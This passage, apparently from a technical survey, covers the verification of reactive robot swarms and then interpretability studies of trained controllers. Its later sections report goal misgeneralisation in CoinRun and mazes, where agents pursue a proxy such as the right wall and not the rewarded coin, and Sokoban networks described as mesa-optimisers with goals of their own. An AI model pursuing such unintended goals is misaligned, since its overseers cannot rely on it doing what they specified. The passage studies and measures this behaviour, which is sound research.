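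Some groups don't even need the switch. *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) gives a simplified list of Steels's rules in which a robot moves randomly when no other rule applies. A robot that senses crumbs picks one up and moves away from the vehicle, using the sound to tell direction. Every rule's condition is something the robot can sense at that moment. But like the corridor robot, it would pick up a delivered sample again if it could still sense the sample.

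Gauci showed that robots can gather in one place without arithmetic or run-time memory. Each robot has a single sensor that detects whether another robot is in its line of sight, so its controller needs only two entries, one for "yes" and one for "no". Gauci used a search program to find the controllers. Gathering was a goal of the search, but no robot contained a description of it.

### Predictions from Steels's rules

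The designer can limit in advance how far the robots roam. An exploring robot turns back when no neighbouring cell is quieter, which happens where the sound fades out, because every cell beyond that point is silent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sound has strength 50 at the vehicle and loses one unit per cell. The robots will then turn back 50 cells out and normally miss a cluster 60 cells away. The designer can bring that cluster within range by making the sound louder.

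This limit has exceptions. In a corner formed by obstacles, a robot may find no quieter neighbour and turn back early. A random turn at an obstacle near the edge may also take it out of range. Steels expected a lost robot to fall back on random movement. If the vehicle drives off, the sound moves with it and the robots follow, as long as the vehicle doesn't go too fast.

We can also calculate when a trail will grow. Steels gives no such formula, but it follows from the rules for crumbs. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the robots passing over a cell of the trail are loaded. Each loaded robot adds two crumbs and each empty one removes one, so the average change per pass is

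2*f* − (1 − *f*) = 3*f* − 1.

The trail grows if more than a third of the passes are loaded and shrinks if fewer are. If every robot walks out empty and comes back loaded along the same cells, half the passes are loaded and each round trip adds one crumb to each of those cells. Once the samples are gone, no passes are loaded, and a cell with five crumbs is bare after five passes.

Suppose that only a fraction *q* of the robots that walk out find a sample, and the rest come back empty along the trail. Then *f* = *q*/2, so the trail grows only if more than two thirds of the robots succeed. If the unsuccessful robots wander off instead, *f* = *q*/(1 + *q*), and the trail grows if more than half succeed.

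These are averages, and a new trail is fragile because the first loaded robot leaves only two crumbs on each cell, which two empty robots in a row can erase. The robots also need enough crumbs, because each successful round trip on a 40-cell trail puts down 80 and picks up 40. The value of *f* depends on how many robots there are and where the samples lie, so the rules alone don't determine it. To predict that a group will finish its task, the designer has to follow the robots and the trail together.

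Steels also claimed that losing a robot would reduce the group's performance without stopping it. This is plausible for a robot that stops completely, but the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) mentions a study of robot swarms in which the partial failure of a robot caused more trouble than a total failure. This could happen under Steels's rules if a robot's gripper sensor were stuck on "carrying". The robot would go to the vehicle and stay there, dropping two crumbs at every step until it ran out, and the pile would attract empty robots that should be searching.

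### Keeping a swarm connected

Steels's evidence came from simulated runs. Later researchers tried to cover all possible runs of a robot *swarm*, a group of simple, usually identical robots with no central control. Winfield, Sa and colleagues proposed writing the desired group behaviour in temporal logic, using a swarm connected by short-range radio as their example.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then applied model checking to the *alpha algorithm*, which the roboticist Julien Nembrini had designed to keep such a swarm together. Each robot counts the others within radio range and compares the number with a threshold, α:

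- If it has at least α neighbours, it is connected and moves forward.
- If it loses its connection, it turns around and goes back.
- When it is connected again, it turns left or right at random, so that the swarm doesn't collapse into a clump.

Dixon and colleagues put the robots on a small square grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. A robot could detect others in the eight squares around it, and α was 1. The specification required every robot to be connected infinitely often, so it allowed a robot to lose contact for a while but not permanently.

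The researchers tried several assumptions about the order in which the robots move.

| Order of movement | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with any order and any finite delay | fails | fails |
| One at a time, each once per round in any order | fails | fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | fails | fails |
| All at the same time | succeeds | fails |

Dixon and colleagues got the same results on every grid they tried, from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 for two robots, and 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 for three. When the robots take turns, one may have to wait before it can react to losing contact, and the two can travel in the same direction forever, just out of range. They considered simultaneous movement the most realistic assumption, because the physical robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections often.

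When two robots move at the same time and lose contact, both turn back and meet again. With three robots, this can fail. In one run, two robots travel north together while the third goes south. After one step, the third loses contact and turns north too. The other two are still in contact with each other, so neither turns back. All three move at the same speed, so the third stays two squares behind forever.

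Doubling the radio range didn't help. Raising α to 2 didn't either, because all three robots could then lose contact and travel in the same direction, each looking for the others. The failures seemed to match a flaw roboticists already knew about, and Dixon and colleagues reproduced them in a separate simulation. The failing runs from the model checker show the designer which situation the rules mishandle.

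The main limitation is the size of the models. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face four directions and be in either of two modes, which gives 200 states. Two robots have up to 40,000 joint states, three have up to 8 million, and ten have up to about 10²³. Checking two robots that moved together took less than a second, but checking three robots on the 6 × 6 grid took more than an hour.

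Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reduced the number of states in the same algorithm by recording positions relative to a reference. Shifting the whole swarm across the grid doesn't change how the robots will behave, so on a 5 × 5 grid this could cut the number of states by a factor of up to 25. For ten robots, that would still leave more than 10²¹ states.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

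For a large swarm, it may be enough to know how many robots are doing each activity. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, applied this idea to robots that search for food, bring it to a nest and rest. Each robot is always searching, grabbing, depositing, going home empty or resting. The model counts the robots in each activity and ignores where they are.

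For 100 robots, tracking each one's activity separately would give 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁰. Recording only how many robots are doing each activity reduces this to about 4.6 million. The full model is larger because it also tracks times and energy, but Konur and colleagues could analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots with PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities.

Searching uses energy and food provides it. In simulation, the swarm gained energy when a robot's chance of finding food at each step was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below 0.5. PRISM then gave these results:

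- The probability was 0.59 that the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level from time 2,000 to time 10,000.
- When food gradually became scarcer, a swarm that started with 2 million units never fell below 1.9 million before the time limit.
- When the robots' recent success determined how many of them rested, the probability was 0.99 that at least ten would always be searching after time 2,000.

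The figure of 0.59 seems to reflect the range of conditions Konur and colleagues included more than the luck of a particular swarm. They varied the number of robots and let the chance of finding food take every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Their equations replace individual chances with average numbers of robots, rounded to whole numbers.

The averages also don't show rare events, such as every robot failing to find food at once. The model ignores positions, so it can't show whether the robots stay together or whether a crumb trail leads anywhere. At the other extreme, *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes work in which each robot's model was very close to its real controller, and model checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

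Konur and colleagues took their basic model from earlier work on foraging robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses data from detailed simulations to set the numbers in a formal model of the whole swarm. The proof then depends on whether the simulations resemble the real robots.

Researchers have also analysed swarms closer to Steels's. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) studies flying vehicles that follow an algorithm inspired by foraging ants. *A Stigmergy-Based Design for a Minimalistic Foraging Robotic Swarm* covers robots that coordinate by changing their surroundings, and derives results about which places the robots can reach and how long they take.

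### Proofs for any number of robots

Checking a swarm of 500 robots doesn't prove anything about a swarm of 501. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) looked for a single check that would cover a swarm of any size.

Suppose the specification is that every robot is connected again and again. Since the robots are identical, it is enough to prove this for robot 1, whatever the others do. Kouvaros and Lomuscio model robot 1 in full and replace all the others with one abstract robot. Its state is the set of states that at least one of the others is in. If some of the others are in state A and the rest are in state B, the abstract state is {A, B}, however many robots are in each.

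When one of these robots moves from A to B, the abstract state becomes {B} if it was the last robot in A, and stays {A, B} if others remain there. The model allows both outcomes, so every run of a real swarm has a matching run in the model. A specification that is true in all the model's runs is therefore true for every swarm with more than one robot. The same method works for specifications about two or more robots at a time, if the model includes those robots in full.

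A failure in the abstract model does not prove that a real swarm can fail. The model doesn't track how many robots are in A, so it includes a run in which robots keep leaving A, none come back, and A never becomes empty, which is impossible for a finite swarm. To deal with such cases, Kouvaros and Lomuscio also look for a *cutoff*, a number of robots that is sufficient to check for a given specification. They applied their method to the alpha algorithm on a finite grid. No method could prove success for every swarm size with the settings that failed for three robots in Dixon and colleagues' model.

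The abstract model is finite, but it can be very large. A robot with 200 individual states gives up to 2²⁰⁰ abstract states.

*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) avoids analysing the states of the whole swarm. It covers identical, reactive robots that don't communicate and sense only their near neighbours. The designer chooses a pattern, derives rules for the individual robots, and uses a proof procedure to check that the robots can form the pattern from any starting arrangement. The procedure works with what a single robot can sense and do, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the size of the swarm. It also applies when the robots move at different times and in unlimited space. The proof sets no deadline for forming the pattern, but it rules out arrangements in which the swarm is stuck permanently.

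### Checking a swarm while it flies

*Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) uses Z, a formal specification language based on sets and logic, to describe robots that arrange themselves into a shape. The specification defines the task precisely but doesn't by itself prove that the robots will carry it out.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes the strongest recent test, in which drones flew outdoors and checked for collisions during flight. The checks use *reachability analysis*, which calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach within a given time. If the regions two drones could reach don't overlap at any moment in that time, the drones can't collide during it.

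The researchers made 140 flights in six swarm deployments with commercially available hardware. They measured how long the calculations could take and how long messages took to reach the other drones, because a check that arrives too late is useless. A larger swarm requires more calculation and more messages, so the designer has to balance the number of drones against how far ahead they look and how often they check.

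Checking during flight avoids searching every state in advance, because the drones check only what could happen next from where they are. This checking covers a maintenance task, avoiding collisions, and doesn't prove that the swarm will finish its mission. Tests like this are also rare. Of 330 papers the researchers surveyed on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms, only 8% included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% involved more than three aircraft.

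### Edmonds and Bryson's argument

All these methods restrict the swarm or the specification. In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson argued that some restriction is necessary. They gave two proofs, both based on Alan Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input.

One proof shows that no program can check every controller against every specification if the specification language includes basic arithmetic. For any number *n*, such a language can describe the correct table of which of the first *n* programs halt on each of the first *n* inputs. If a checking program existed, we could list every possible table of 0s and 1s (there are 512 for *n* = 3) and check each against this specification until one passed. That table would show which programs halt on which inputs. Since we could do this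 for every *n*, we would have solved Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

The tables in this proof are finite, so making the robots finite doesn't by itself avoid the result. The difficulty comes from the specification, which concerns other programs that may run forever. A designer who wants samples to reach the vehicle or robots to stay within radio range doesn't need such a specification. If the model has finitely many states and the specification is a temporal-logic formula about them, model checking always gives an answer, given enough time and memory.

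Edmonds and Bryson's other proof concerns a group of agents, each with a few fixed plans and a store holding a whole number. Each store grows by one at every step. An agent's plan may give units from its store to other agents, and which plan comes next depends on whether some agent's store is zero. Groups like this can compute anything a computer can, so no program can answer every question about what they will eventually do.

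Steels's crumbs show how simple robots could acquire such stores. Robots can use a pile of crumbs as a number that they raise, lower and compare with zero. If piles could grow without limit, even one robot with a suitable program could use a few of them to compute anything computable. But Steels gives each robot a limited supply of crumbs, so a group with a finite number of robots and cells has a finite number of states, and the proof doesn't apply.

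A system can have a finite number of states and still have too many to check one by one. If Steels's simulation ran on a grid of 20 × 20 cells with eight robots, each robot would have 400 possible positions, two switch settings, and either a sample or none, so the robots alone would have about 4 × 10²⁵ joint states. If each cell could hold from zero to nine crumbs, the crumbs could be arranged in 10⁴⁰⁰ ways. The crumb trail, which the robots use instead of memory, therefore makes an exhaustive search impossible.

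Both proofs rule out a method that works for every case, but a designer may still be able to prove something about a particular group. The proof about pattern formation covers swarms of any size in unlimited space by using the structure of one kind of rule.

Edmonds and Bryson also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on infinity. Many systems operate among other systems and people that adapt to them, so their designers can't write down the environment in advance. Edmonds and Bryson cite Wooldridge and Jennings's advice to use no more than about ten agents, and object that such limits exclude the situations where groups of agents are most needed. They recommend publishing each program with testable claims about its behaviour, and recording the number of test runs and the range of conditions for each claim. For Steels's robots, this record would list 100 samples, 8 to 256 robots and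 50 runs, so a designer who wanted to send 1,000 robots would know that nobody had tested that case.

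## Trained controllers that may form goals of their own

Many current controllers are neural networks trained by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The designer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action and its result. As the network acts in its environment, a training algorithm adjusts its connections so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. The method is *model-free* if nobody gives the network a model of its environment to plan with. After training, the designer can switch the reward off. The network then turns what it senses, and sometimes what it remembers, into actions, although nobody has given it a description of a goal or a procedure for planning.

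### What a reward fixes in advance

A reward function is a kind of task specification, because it gives every run a score. If reaching a coin earns ten points and nothing else earns points, the designer has specified an achievement task for every level that could contain a coin.

Training uses only the rewards from runs that occur. Suppose we train a controller in the five-cell corridor and reward it for picking up the sample, which is always on cell 4. One possible controller walks right until it senses the sample and then picks it up. Another walks right until it hits the end wall and then closes its gripper. Both earn the same reward in every training run, so the rewards don't favor either one. Which one we get depends on the network's structure and the details of the training algorithm. If we later move the sample to cell 2, the second controller walks past it.

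The reward specifies how to judge the controller, but it doesn't determine what the controller will do in environments it wasn't trained in. It doesn't guarantee success in the training environments either, because training may produce a mediocre controller. A guarantee requires a separate proof, such as a certificate.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this problem in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns ten points. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

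The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what the reward specified.

An agent that ignores the coin will still reach it by chance fairly often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained by an alternative method went back for the coin in the same situation and got it in 65.42% of levels overall.

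"Run to the wall" would explain the agents' behaviour as well as "run right" does. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to run right.

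The designer specified that the agent should get the coin, but an observer would say it was trying to get as far right as possible. The agent need not store either goal in memory. The corridor robot's rule "otherwise: step right" also sends it right without describing a destination. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes.

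More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. The training levels work like an unstated assumption about the environment. A designer who notices the assumption can remove it, but it isn't always easy to notice. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, although the reward had never specified whether colour or shape mattered.

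### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices from an agent's training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

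The choices were consistent, even though nothing in training required this, since these agents had only seen one object at a time. For each agent, object scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Brown and Young's model explains the scores by adding up a value for each feature. In a simplified version, training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape equally until they add up to a fixed total, say 4.

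| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second stage, the red ring already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more. The agent ends up valuing crosses above rings, although it trained on a ring last. If it has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, their values differ by 1, so it picks the cross with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%.

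The real agents showed the same effects. They still valued features from the first stage after the second, and when the two stages shared a feature, the new feature gained less value. The full model also lets some features count for more than others, and shape usually counted for more than colour. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, and all the agents used one kind of network in one kind of maze. The scores summarise the agents' choices and don't show that the networks contain anything like them.

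### Looking for the cheese inside a network

A designer can check a small enough controller by reading it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose controller is a readable decision tree. The goal was always in the same corner during training. The researchers saw from the tree that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal elsewhere confirmed this. Neural networks are much harder to read, so researchers examine their *activations*, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

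*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how near the cheese was.

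About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 grids of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers raised one of the 32,768 activations, at a place with no cheese, the network often went to that part of the maze instead. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

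Mini and colleagues call these activations goal representations. But they could also be described as a record of where the cheese is, with the tendency to go there built into the rest of the network. On this reading, the edit gives the network false information about the cheese's location, much as holding down the switch in the corridor robot's gripper would send the robot back to base with nothing. One result favours this reading. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the network didn't head for that location, just as it often doesn't head for real cheese that far away. So the activations seem to indicate where the cheese is even when the network isn't heading for it.

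### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban gives clearer evidence, because a player has to prepare for later moves. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. It can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well and solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move. Because it has this memory, it is not a reactive agent, but nobody specified what the memory should hold.

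In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether this kind of network plans. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans and evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influenced its actions.

They looked for the plans using *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer and had 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did much better than similar ones that were given the board instead of the network's memory.

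Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network began with a short route that couldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, though they are weaker evidence than the probes' measured accuracy.

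### Changing the plan and giving it time

Bush and colleagues next altered the plans. A probe has a list of 32 numbers for each answer it can give. Adding the list for "never" to the network's memory of a square makes the probe more likely to answer that the agent will never go there. The researchers added this list along the shorter of two routes, and the list for a direction at the start of the longer one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they made similar changes using probes with random numbers.

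| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: real probe | Random probe | Agent pushes a box the long way: real probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure comes from 200 specially designed levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The results with random probes varied widely, but the real probes did better in every case.

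The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. The board didn't change during those steps, but the plan in the network's memory predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes began to find good plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network had learned to give itself time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels it solved only with this wait, the network otherwise tended to push its first box onto a target too soon.

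### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 that hold the plan. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels held from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

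The plan develops as follows:

1. Connections from the input mark the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other connections extend each path by a few squares at a time.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The last step partly settles a disagreement. In 2024 Taufeeque's team found no sign that the network compared several plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence in this result. The later study shows that paths do compete, but the numbers in the channels don't reflect a path's length, even though the agent lost reward for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two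 paths.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. Whether it counts as one depends on how much we require such a system to compare alternatives. It does have stored goals, since its memory specifies which box should go to which target and guides each push, as a map guided Toto, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, to a landmark. Nobody has found a similar record of the general aim of getting every box onto a target. That aim seems to lie in the fixed connections that start paths at the targets, much as Pengi's aim of killing bees lay in its wiring. This would explain why, once the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

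In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They were better at finding the network's plans with probes than at altering those plans, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. They had no internet access, but Bush and colleagues' paper was already public, so the underlying models may have learned about it in training.

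### What would show a stored goal

The Sokoban studies suggest three tests for a stored goal:

- **Decoding:** a simple probe can read the goal from the agent's internal state, and does better than one that sees only the agent's surroundings.
- **Use:** the agent does worse at the task when researchers erase that part of its state.
- **Alteration:** when researchers replace the goal with another, the agent pursues the new one.

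Decoding alone is weak evidence of a stored goal. In Rosenschein's sense, a machine's state that carries some information also carries everything that follows from it, including facts the machine never uses. The corridor robot's gripper switch carries the information that the robot will soon be at the base, so a probe could read a future outcome from a robot with no stored goal.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues scored each probe's accuracy from 0 to 100, then measured how often using the probe to edit the network changed the agent's action as intended. They found that the gap between the two measures can be large.

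| What the probe predicts | Accuracy score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

"Which target comes next" sounds the most like a goal, but editing it hardly affected the agent. The low figure for the agent's own direction isn't directly comparable with Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%. Bush and colleagues used simple levels and edited several squares repeatedly, while Taufeeque's team used difficult levels and edited one square. The 2025 study also found that the agent's planned direction matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and that the probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Editing the right channels directly raised the best-case success rate for the agent's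 direction from 20.7% to 53.2%.

A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about probes that recovered the position in a board game from a network trained only on lists of moves. Editing the recovered position changed the network's moves to match, which is better evidence than the decoding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a probe that predicts all the steps of a plan at once, because a probe that predicted them one by one could use its earlier predictions to compute the later steps.

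Altering a network can also mislead, because almost any large enough edit changes what the network does. In *ManipScope* (2026), researchers replaced a robot arm controller's representation of the near future with one from a task with a different target. The edit changed the commands to the joints by about 0.03 radians, but it did not clearly change the goal, since the shift in favour of the new target was only 0.56 millimetres and its 95% interval included zero.

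Even a goal or plan that passes all three tests may not always determine the controller's action. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) shows that a strong chess network considers future moves in complicated positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies positions where this look-ahead works but the network's learned preferences for certain moves override it.

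### Lacking a goal by design and in fact

Agre and Chapman chose every gate in Pengi and left out a stored goal, which anyone can confirm by inspecting the wiring. The researchers who trained the Sokoban network also left one out, but training produced one. Knowing how someone built a trained agent therefore doesn't tell us whether it stores a goal. Competent behaviour doesn't tell us either, since the CoinRun agent may run to the right without storing any destination.

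The goal can also be outside the network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a code-writing language model prompts that listed two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. Using 122 *attention heads*, the components that fetch information from earlier text, they could usually read the next subtask from the model's activations several words or symbols before the model began to write it. When they copied this encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same subtask in C++.

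The encoding lasts while the model writes the code for a subtask, but the model doesn't seem to carry it from one step to the next. It appears to reread the list in the prompt at each step, compare it with what it has written, and work out what remains. Changing what the attention heads read from the list made the model switch subtasks halfway through. Chapman's program Blockhead used the stack of blocks it was copying in a similar way. As with the crumb trails of Steels's robots, whether the model stores its goal depends on whether we count the text as part of its memory.

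Showing that a trained agent has no stored goal is harder than showing that it has one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that language models use different mechanisms to plan in different tasks, so a search in one task can miss what the model does in another. Networks also contain redundant components. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped their 122 heads from reading the task, the model still completed most subtasks, and its performance fell sharply only when they stopped 250.

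## What behaviour reveals about goals and world models

Researchers can't always look inside an agent, and what they find there is often hard to interpret. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour has to infer a goal from it.

### A goal for every controller

In its original form, the corridor robot brings the sample to the base, then keeps picking it up and dropping it there forever. Suppose two observers score the same run. The first gives the robot a point each time it drops the sample at the base. By this measure the robot is perfect, because no robot could score before the tenth action or more often than every second action after that. The second observer gives a point for every moment the sample lies at the base. By this measure the robot does badly, because after delivery the sample spends half its time in the gripper.

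We can find a reward that makes any controller look perfect. Let π(*s*) be the action it takes in state *s*, and define

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

For any controller, we can define a reward that is highest when the controller does exactly what it already does. The controller then receives the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal. If it has a memory, we include its history in the state. The same method works for a robot that pushes against a wall forever, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximises *some* reward.

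### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Agents also make mistakes, which gives the observer a second unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which includes all the person's biases and turns rewards into behaviour. The observer sees only that behaviour, π = *p*(*R*).

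For any behaviour π and any reward *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Anyone with such a program can run the planner on the reward and get the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But three useless explanations are hardly any longer than that:

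- the agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces this behaviour;
- the reward pays for exactly the agent's own actions, and the agent always takes the action that pays most at once;
- the reward penalises exactly the agent's own actions, and the agent always takes the action that pays least at once.

A sensible explanation also has to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, as when we say that someone wants to be healthy but has trouble resisting cake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation gives another of about the same length. By this measure, the explanation that a corridor robot is rewarded for delivering samples and plans competently is about as simple as the explanation that it is penalised for delivering them and always chooses the worst possible action.

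The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the short one. The theorem about planners doesn't depend on the choice of language.

Watching an agent in enough different environments can narrow down its reward if we know that it acts optimally. But if we don't know the planner that turns its reward into actions, more observation doesn't help, because every reward remains possible even when we can predict all the agent's actions. Whatever an assistant does to serve a person whose planner is unknown, its loss under at least one possible reward is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

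Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions it can't infer from behaviour, such as which choices count as mistakes. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. For a robot, we can ask the designer what to assume.

### McFarland's three kinds of system

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished three ways in which a system can be related to a goal:

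- A *goal-achieving* system recognises the goal when it arrives, but gets there largely through circumstances. Steels's first robots, which moved at random and picked up any sample they came across, are an example.
- A *goal-seeking* system tends towards the goal because of how it is built, without representing it. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl does this, and so does the corridor robot.
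- A *goal-directed* system contains a representation of the goal that guides its behaviour, as Shakey did.

We can often tell whether a robot is searching at random or heading somewhere. It is harder to tell whether it is goal-seeking or goal-directed, because a robot that plans and a robot that follows four rules can behave in exactly the same way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* justifies attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do, regardless of what is inside it. The reward function that rewards a controller for whatever actions it takes fails this standard, because we would have to know all the actions before we could write it down. "It brings samples to the base" is a much better description, since it lets us predict what the robot will do in a corridor we haven't seen yet.

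### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Nobody thinks a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is trying to stop the water, and the paper points out that the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slides the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

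0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, with the probabilities swapped. A mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left.

The test can also separate means from ends. Suppose we give out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

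A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained controllers the same way, because a controller won't adapt once its training has ended, but the training process would have produced a different controller if the change had been in place during training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

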